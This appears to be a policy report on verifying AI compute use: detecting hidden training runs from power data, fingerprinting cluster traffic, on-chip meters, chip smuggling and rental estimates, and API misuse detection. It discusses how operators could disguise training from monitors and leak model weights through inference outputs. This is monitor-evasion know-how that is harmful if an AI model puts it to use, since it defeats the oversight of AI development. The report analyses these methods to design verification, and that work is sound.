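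However, the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. A busy chip might cause far more false alarms. If each of the 2,304 chips at Glomfjord had its own probe, and each probe produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 260 false alarms an hour.

The method also depends on the operator being honest while the inspector makes the reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that time, the software can learn to treat training as normal and later fail to raise an alarm. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several days and regularly test the monitor with known training. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, so it might be a forbidden training run or a harmless physics simulation.

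In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether one power meter for a whole site could detect AI training, since putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The rhythm's frequency drifts as individual chips slow down, so the researchers used a technique that can track it. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the technique detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

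A day has 288 five-minute periods, so acting on each one separately would produce nearly three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine results across periods. Their strongest disguise hid training in 73% of individual periods, but they still caught 87% of such runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. In an experiment with a very small model, the disguise also required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

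These detection rates all come from simulated data. The training simulation is based on published measurements, but the authors devised the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Other workloads that repeat at regular intervals, including some forms of inference, can also trigger the detector.

### When the operator wants to deceive

An accuracy of 97% is the share of a particular set of recordings that software labelled correctly, not the chance of catching a cheating operator. Researchers chose the few kinds of disguise used in these tests, but a determined operator could try many more in private and use only those that work. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and his recordings leave out the disguise that had caused Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

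The experiments were also small. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on one chip, while leading developers train far larger models on tens of thousands of chips. Large runs might be easier to recognise because so many chips work in step, but nobody has published a test at that scale. Sensors also can't monitor data centres that the authorities don't know about.

Even an imperfect detector can discourage cheating. A company that would lose between 28% and 69% of its training speed by disguising its work may decide to declare it instead. A state with spare chips and a military reason for secrecy might accept the loss. The test results are therefore more encouraging for domestic regulation than for a treaty between rivals.

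### Why electricity use does not give a chip count

Malaysia's planned disclosure law would collect figures on electricity use and chip imports. The electricity figures could not replace the import figures, because chips differ widely in how much work they do per kilowatt-hour.

Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips. The same power could run only about 214 H100s at their maximum of 700 watts each, but those H100s would have a total processing performance of 3.4 million, compared with 1.9 million for the A100s. Someone who had only the electricity bill could be wrong about the number of chips by almost half, and about their computing power by even more.

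A whole-building meter adds further uncertainty because it also measures the power used by cooling and ordinary servers. Chips that are busy half the time draw much less power on average than chips that run constantly, and chips that are switched off draw none. Climate models and other scientific computing can use as much electricity as AI.

Power data are more useful for ruling out large training runs. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 38,000 H100s, which need around 27 megawatts before cooling. Enough B200s to do the same work, at up to 1,000 watts each, would need about 17 megawatts. A site with a 10-megawatt supply could not host that run with either chip. Kimpson cites related work suggesting that power data put a much tighter limit on how much computing could be hidden if the inspector can also re-run the declared work and measure the power it needs.

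### Auditing a provider's logs

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits based on records that cloud companies already keep. Twice a year, a provider would use the FLOP formula that Heim and colleagues suggested to calculate how much compute it had supplied to each customer. It would check the total for all customers against all the chip-hours it had billed and send the result to BIS or an accredited auditor.

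An auditor could also compare the total chip-hours logged with the number the site's chips could provide. Over 184 days, 2,304 chips provide about 10.2 million chip-hours. If the provider's logs show 8 million hours for customers and 1 million for maintenance and idle time, about 1.2 million are unaccounted for. If the chips are B200s running at 40% utilisation, those hours would be enough for nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under 40% of the EU's threshold.

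This comparison works only if the auditor knows the true number of chips, which requires a visit or a reliable register. The provider could also record secret work as idle time. Using a current probe on a sample of supposedly idle chips would help detect this.

Providers' billing systems are well established, but Avellar and Grunewald class the audit as novel, meaning that neither export officials nor other inspection systems use anything like it yet.

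### Recording a cluster's traffic

A hidden training run is of little use if the operator cannot get the finished model out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose recording everything that enters or leaves. Their design, from June 2026, works as follows:

1. All traffic between the AI chips and the outside world passes through a special gateway.
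2. The gateway resets technical details of each message, such as its exact timing, that could carry hidden information.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data say.
4. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the recorded result.

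The inspector can check a random sample instead of everything. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

The design also deals with the problem that neither an American inspector nor a Chinese operator would trust a gateway made in the other's country. Optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fibre, would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

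Nobody has built the gateway. Its designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months with fairly cheap parts. They have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre can carry 100,000 megabits per second.

The main remaining gap is that an operator could smuggle information out in the models' answers. Repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same text, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which could carry hidden data. Under the paper's worst-case assumptions, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte, enough to hold a large model, in under three days. Methods for making inference exactly repeatable are improving and would largely close this gap. The design also assumes that guards and physical checks prevent any other connection to the outside.

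### Meters inside the chip

A meter in the chip could count FLOP directly, without relying on bills or power readings. The cheapest of the three approaches Ansari describes would adapt counters that H100s already have, but engineers designed these to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's own software. Another approach would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which uses up an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand circuits of at most 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

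The remaining approach would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. One processor would be easier to protect than thousands of separate circuits. But all the monitoring would depend on that one component, and nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing research and development and cites an assessment that found no working prototype. Such a meter would also not record any of the work done on the millions of chips already in use.

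### Why the methods a treaty needs are the least ready

Billing records work as evidence when the government trusts the provider, and usage counters work when the provider is monitoring its own tenants. In a treaty between the United States and China, neither government would trust the other's companies, data centres or chips, so each would need evidence that the other could not fake. Most of the methods that might provide such evidence have not been built.

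Ansari reached this conclusion in April 2026 after assessing 20 mechanisms. He found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were also the least developed: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and limits built into the hardware. Some of his other findings are already out of date. He wrote that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power data, but two of the studies from that autumn provide them.

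Avellar and Grunewald included only methods that governments could introduce within about a year. Most of these concern where chips are and who buys them. Only two check what customers use the chips for, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the log audit as medium in effectiveness and the other as low.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about the long run. They interviewed 18 experts and found plausible solutions to every problem they identified. But they expect that states could get round both on-chip features and external devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could start sooner because they need no new technology. It is also unclear how well these would work, particularly in a country that punishes whistleblowers severely.

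### Objections and replies

False alarms could overwhelm inspectors and expose honest companies to repeated investigations. Kimpson replies that an alarm should do no more than start an inquiry, as an anomaly does in nuclear inspections. Port inspectors treat an expired certificate the same way. This answer is good if alarms are rare and the operator can resolve them quickly, but an inquiry that requires access to a developer's code would be expensive and might reveal trade secrets.

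Monitoring equipment can also help spies. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the structure and parameters of models, and that others have recovered users' text from traces of a model's internal activity. A thief could therefore learn much more from a probe than whether a chip is training. One remedy is to take fewer readings. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their results hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, and a site meter that takes two readings a second would reveal less still. Neither study tested how much private information remains in the less frequent readings.

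Chip makers object most strongly to remote controls. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. A kill switch for AI chips would be an even more attractive target, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut down computers at hospitals and banks as well as at AI developers.

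This argument is strong against remote shutdown but weaker against location checks, because a chip can sign a reply to a landmark server without accepting any commands. Nvidia is developing software that does much the same. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both monitor and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A government could therefore require chips to prove their location and forbid any means of disabling them remotely. Buyers would still have to trust the maker's word that the chip does nothing more, which Chinese regulators already doubt.

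## The enforcement record on chips and rented computing power

Export officials routinely use only one of these methods, visits to data centres. Otherwise, enforcement has relied on shipping records, tips, sellers' files and newspaper reports. It has had to deal both with smugglers who take chips into China in breach of American export rules and with Chinese customers who use chips in third countries over a network. Most companies and lawyers considered this remote use legal until November 2026.

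### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Later estimates build on this one. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates a total, producing a range of results. The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers. In the other, cloud companies in third countries order large lots from server makers and send part of them on to China.

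Most of the inputs to the estimate come from press reports, in which brokers described single orders worth $103 million and $120 million. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

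Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how much computing power was smuggled into China. The diversion estimate starts with the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It subtracts an amount for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then adds a larger amount for undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by how much each sells, giving about 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

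The diversion estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that becomes public, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It allows for anything from 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. A share of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a share of 80%.

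Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100 equivalents, or 89%. Prosecutors have yet to prove the Super Micro case in court, and the evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

Epoch AI compares its result with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, after converting them to the same unit.

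| Estimate | Period | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because they share inputs. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and their sales largely from CNAS. An error in the original assumptions would affect all of them.

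C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, used trade data to document 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese procurement records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. If the Super Micro allegations are even partly true, the findings understate it by a wide margin, since those allegations concern goods worth nearly 200 times as much as the 50 shipments.

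### Smuggled chips and China's lawful supply

According to Epoch AI, the publicly alleged diversions equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or produced itself, which implies a lawful supply of roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's total at Epoch AI's median estimate, and more than half at the upper end of its range. CNAS's median estimates for 2024 were much lower, at 10% of the computing power that China acquired for training and 6% for inference.

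China's legal supply of AI chips depends heavily on American policy. Before the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, the equivalent of around 220,000 H100s. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the three months after the restriction. The restriction was probably not the only reason for this trade, since the smugglers mainly sold chips more powerful than the H20, but it removed the main legal alternative.

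The US has since loosened its export controls. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the licensing route BIS opened in January 2026 could allow exports of up to a million chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies could not order the chips for several months, and then only for certain institutions and uses. Domestic chips add less to China's supply, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

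If smuggling falls in 2026, legal sales may therefore deserve as much credit as enforcement.

### Prosecutions and how they began

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The largest is *United States v. Liaw*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls a landmark case. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth arrived there.

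In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a $160 million case in Texas involving H100 and H200 chips. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reports that investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and that the defendants face maximum sentences of 10 or 20 years. Citing a plea deal by Hao Global, one of the companies in the case, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. In autumn 2026 police arrested a Californian accused of smuggling chips worth more than $300 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Smaller American cases involve about 1,600 chips from ALX Solutions, a California company, and 400 older A100s from Janford Realtor in Florida.

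Singapore brought its own case in February 2025, charging three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. They are accused of misleading their suppliers about who would use the servers, which is an offence in Singapore whether or not it also breaks American export law.

| Case | Alleged value | Outcome so far | Publicly known lead or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | Three people indicted in March 2026 | BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer |
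| Singapore fraud case | $390 million | Three people charged | Anonymous tip |
| California arrest | Over $300 million | One person charged | No lead announced |
| Hao Global and others | $160 million | One plea deal, two further people charged, over $50 million seized | Payments from China, false shipping papers |

In these accounts, no routine end-use check started a case. Visits by sellers don't necessarily help either. Epoch AI cites press coverage of a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection, but its staff came to check that the equipment was properly installed. The public learned of the order from a reporter.

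The seller's records are often the best evidence, because they contain serial numbers, delivery addresses and payments. In the Super Micro case, however, one of the accused was a director and executive vice president of the seller. If the charges are true, someone helping the customer would have been partly responsible for any know-your-customer check by that company.

BIS's civil penalties on companies have been much larger than the sums it recovered from smugglers. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over chip-design software, and Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler (2026) cited a rise in total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 as a sign of tougher enforcement. But Cadence alone accounted for 88% of the $108 million in civil penalties that year,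 so such totals mostly reflect whether BIS settled a big case.

The number of indictments, which rose from 112 to 162, is a somewhat better measure, but many BIS cases have nothing to do with AI. The bureau's list of convictions for fiscal year 2025 includes people who sent firearms to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

### The export bureau's staff and budget

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the year, and 25 of its officials worked abroad. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. Kessler was arguing for more money, but GAO, Congress's audit office, had also found problems. It reported that BIS as a whole grew from 403 funded positions to 585 between 2013 and 2024 and had no long-term plan for how many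 people it needed.

CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, more than the enforcement unit's budget for 2026.

Officers abroad are spread thinnest where they are needed most. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted officers in nine foreign locations, with one responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

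In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before shipment. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, which officials rate as favourable, unfavourable or, if they cannot tell which, unverified. BIS should then open an inquiry into unfavourable cases and put companies with an unfavourable or unverified rating on a watch list.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined how well BIS verified exports to China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports for verification, or about one in 10,000. Most goods sold to China are harmless and need no licence, so this low rate is less damaging than what the audit found about the selected shipments. Of the 642 verifications from 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in the computer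 system. Officials had never carried out 23 of those 99, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had not put companies with bad results on its watch list.

Managers learned about the overdue checks from the auditors because the software does not alert anyone to them. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations. An earlier audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General on exports to Russia and Belarus had found weaknesses in how BIS picks out risky shipments.

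### Inspections per ship and per data centre

Asia-Pacific port authorities carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. BIS made about a twentieth as many visits worldwide, covering all controlled products, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The agency does not publish how many of these visits were to data centres, so outsiders cannot calculate an exact rate for AI installations.

But matching the ports' coverage would take few people, because there are far fewer large data centres than ships. Malaysia had 55 operating data centres in November 2026 (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). The Asia-Pacific ports average about 1.2 inspections a year for each ship that visits, and at that rate Malaysia's data centres would need about 65 visits a year.

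BIS says that officers stationed abroad carried out about 1,600 checks in 2025, or 88% of its total. That is about 65 checks each for 25 officers. At that rate, one more officer could visit Malaysia's data centres as often as port inspectors board ships.

A proper count would take longer than an ordinary end-use check, which may involve a single machine. Matching thousands of serial numbers takes days and requires technical help and the operator's records. But the administration has asked for 40 more officers, and five would be enough even if each visit took five times as long, though Malaysia would still have to let them in.

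A port inspector can also detain a ship that fails inspection, whereas a BIS official who finds servers missing files a report, and the remaining servers keep running.

### Chinese customers in Southeast Asian data centres

Rental grew because it was an easier way to get the same computing power. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, far out of proportion to their economies. Operators were building data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

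ByteDance's planned use of 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia, through Aolani Cloud, is the largest such arrangement known in detail. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a smaller arrangement for INF Tech, a Shanghai company, to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecommunications company had installed in Jakarta. Tan cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

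As companies understood the rules at the time, all three arrangements were lawful as long as the chips stayed where they were and the customers were not on a sanctions list or doing forbidden work, such as work for the military. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described such rentals as generally permitted. BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule could make them unlawful for any customer that used most of a data centre.

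A data centre called A201, due to open in Malaysia in 2027, is a different case. The New York Times, as reported in the Hindustan Times, says it will have hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia servers, mainly for a Chinese technology company. At the price of Aolani's cluster, about $5 million a rack, five racks would cost about $25 million and exceed the limit in the November rule, so the supplier would almost certainly need a licence.

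The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is even less certain than the amount smuggled. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million H100 equivalents through cloud providers. The upper figure is all the computing power American cloud companies own minus what American AI developers rent, so it is a maximum rather than a likely amount. The lower figure is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

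ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at 2.7 million H100 equivalents, counting rented computing power and chips that China bought, made or smuggled. Another ChinaTalk writer started from the demand for computing and got 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The first analysis concludes that Washington cannot know how much computing power China rents without know-your-customer checks at cloud companies. This is a better argument for such checks than any single smuggling case, because cloud providers can record a customer's location, which customs officers never see.

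### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is an example of how hard it can be to tell smuggling from rental. The company buys Nvidia chips, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them out, largely to Chinese customers. This business was probably legal, but some of the chips allegedly went to China.

Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia says Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS found a network of beneficial owners who may have ties to China, but its evidence is far from proof of those ties.

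The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after, by its own account, it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversions. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. According to the Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out checks at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry.

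Nvidia's listing may have had little immediate effect. Tom's Hardware cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, either from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted it to supply Megaspeed. If both accounts are right, the government was allowing sales to a company it was investigating for smuggling. There can be good reasons for this, such as not alerting a suspect, but neither side has offered one.

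The best-known evidence comes from a press investigation, quoted by Epoch AI, according to which Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips would be worth about $1.7 billion. The gap justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove smuggling, because machines can be in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody counted. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Singapore's police opened a separate investigation that month, and that Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules.

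In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the inquiry and promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, including Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power, secured by a claim on some of their assets. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the listing.

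Seventeen months passed between the site check and the blacklisting. Senators from both parties have demanded an explanation, and Democrats in the House are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department. A port inspector can detain a ship the same afternoon, mostly because the standard is clear and the fault is visible. In this case, investigators had to establish who owned a company, what it had bought through which intermediaries, and where tens of thousands of chips were.

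The blacklisting cuts off new American supplies but leaves existing chips in place. Malaysia's investment authority is therefore advising data centre operators not to house or serve the listed companies. Malaysian officials had earlier made routine verification visits to data centres that Speedmatrix occupied. Tan describes the new measure as advice, so an operator that ignores it would mainly risk its own access to American chips.

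The case shows that a chokepoint can provide evidence for oversight, even though the delay makes it look like a failure of inspection. Without Nvidia's sales records and its count of the chips at the sites, outsiders would have no gap between the two to investigate. They would have found it sooner with a public register of chips.

### Nvidia's conditions on its partners

Nvidia has also tried to influence who rents its chips, apparently partly for commercial reasons. In July 2026 it introduced a programme under which it promises to rent capacity in new AI data centres and guarantees them a minimum income. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Nvidia had told some cloud companies in the programme to lease its chips only to customers Nvidia approved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes the newspaper's further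 claim that Nvidia had put some deals on hold because partners objected and its own staff worried about competition law.

Nvidia denied the alleged pause, saying that the programme "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". In that statement, it didn't say whether it approves its partners' customers.

A condition of this kind works as private enforcement. Nvidia can apply it in Norway, Malaysia and Singapore at the same time, without a treaty or a search warrant, because a cloud company that loses its supply of Nvidia chips has few alternatives. Nvidia's reported refusal to supply companies that mainly serve Chinese customers works the same way. The company has also formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

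The same power is a reason for caution, because a company that can veto its customers' customers can use the veto against rivals, or against cloud companies that buy chips from AMD or Google. A rejected customer has nobody to appeal to. Nvidia also earns money from the sales it is supposed to police. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, so strict checks would have been expensive. The marine insurers had a similar conflict of interest with the shipowners they covered, but the power was divided among twelve insurers.

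Governments could make private checks more reliable by setting the criteria themselves and by requiring Nvidia to report whom it refuses and why. The November rule does some of this by specifying what suppliers should ask. Investigators would also benefit from regular access to Nvidia's records, which they had to request in the Megaspeed case.

### Why more cases need not mean more smuggling

These figures cover only the cases that somebody found. When BIS reports more indictments, smuggling may have increased, or investigators may have become better at finding it. The port figures have the same ambiguity, but port authorities at least know how many ships visited, while nobody knows how many chips smugglers tried to move.

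The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Brokers have to advertise to find buyers, so reporters can find them too. A Chinese company that sets up its own buyer abroad doesn't need to advertise, so such schemes could be common but leave few traces. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers, but it based this judgement largely on cases that became public. Large schemes may also be easier to detect than small ones, because they create gaps in a seller's records.

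Random checks would give the first measurement of how often chips go missing from foreign data centres, a rate for which all the estimates now rest on guesses. Suppose inspectors picked 60 foreign data centres at random from a complete list, counted the chips and found none missing. If one centre in 20 had missing chips, the chance of that result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors could be fairly confident that the true share was lower. Sixty visits are about 3% of the end-use checks that BIS makes each year. The checks would not detect data centres missing from the list.

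Even random checks could not show how many people decided against smuggling because of the risk. Prices might provide some evidence, since smuggled chips should become more expensive relative to legal ones when smuggling becomes riskier. Epoch AI reports that resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. That premium is modest given that a seller can go to prison for 20 years, which suggests that the smugglers did not expect to be caught.

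### Escaping inspection with a ship and with a chip

A tanker in the shadow fleet can sail without Western insurance and under a false flag, but it still has to unload its oil in some port. The authorities there can board it then or when it returns. Evasion at sea therefore depends on finding ports whose governments choose not to act.

Customs officers in Malaysia or Hong Kong can intercept a smuggled chip before it crosses the Chinese border, but it crosses only once and can then run for years in the same building. Smuggled chips are also easy to transport. The $120 million order of 2,400 H100s amounts to about 300 servers, which fit in a few lorries. According to Epoch AI, selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, so the Chinese authorities have no duty to look for them.

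Evading controls on rented chips doesn't require moving any goods, so inspectors can count the machines every year and find none missing. A dishonest customer has to hide its identity instead, and setting up a new company in Singapore may be enough. That costs far less than buying an old tanker to evade oil sanctions.

Access to a rented chip is easier to cut off than access to a smuggled one. The provider can end the service within minutes, and the host state can send police to the data center. A government that knows who is using a rented chip can therefore act at any time.

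The November rule could increase smuggling, because renting and smuggling are substitutes. As long as Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad with little legal risk, they had less reason to pay smugglers. If the rule makes renting much harder, some customers will turn to Huawei or to licensed H200s, but others may try to smuggle chips into China. BIS would then have to intercept the chips at the border, where its record is weakest, and could no longer trace the computing work through a provider's bills.

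## What companies running AI interfaces have detected and missed

A developer that can't rent or smuggle enough American chips can still benefit from them by sending questions to an American model and training its own model on the answers. This requires no chip shipment or contract between the developer and a compute provider, so the company that runs the API gateway is best placed to notice it. OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024, and Anthropic has published several since March 2025.

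### What a gateway operator can see

Ansari compared the gateways of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four count the tokens in each request and answer, and separately count the tokens the model uses for internal reasoning. The operator also has the customer's account, payment details and network address, and usually the text of the conversation.

Misuse can look innocent even to someone who reads the full text of a conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, although the studio advertised its service as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation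 revealed the fraud, so an investigator had to look at the whole operation to find it.

### From sign-up to suspension

Gateway operators check new customers less thoroughly than banks do. Ansari distinguishes their account checks from the full know-your-customer checks required by regulation. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it notices signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. A customer may therefore have used the model for some time before anyone asks who they are. Egan and Heim, by contrast, wanted providers to identify large customers before those customers reached a threshold.

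Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. This rule would exclude Spring, which rents the chips at Glomfjord, but Anthropic could enforce it only if it knew about Spring's reported owner.

Software called classifiers screens customers' requests for dangerous content and can block them. The operator can also limit the number of requests, reserve some abilities for approved customers, suspend accounts and inform the authorities. Anthropic says it shares information with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", so it decides when to share.

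Classifiers work best when a request has few harmless uses. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. But Anthropic's classifier let through most of the work on two toxin projects, as the company had designed it to do, because similar research can produce painkillers. Another researcher worked on bird flu for several weeks with older, weaker Claude models, which Anthropic believes gave only limited help.

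Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably tell what a scientist intends, and that the company should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. This is sensible, but it leaves a private company to decide which scientists qualify.

### What the threat reports count

OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, about two a month. That is few for a service as large as ChatGPT. Either organised misuse is rare, or OpenAI finds or publishes only a little of it. The count doesn't show which, because it includes only operations that investigators found and the company chose to report.

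Some discoveries depended on outsiders. For example, OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

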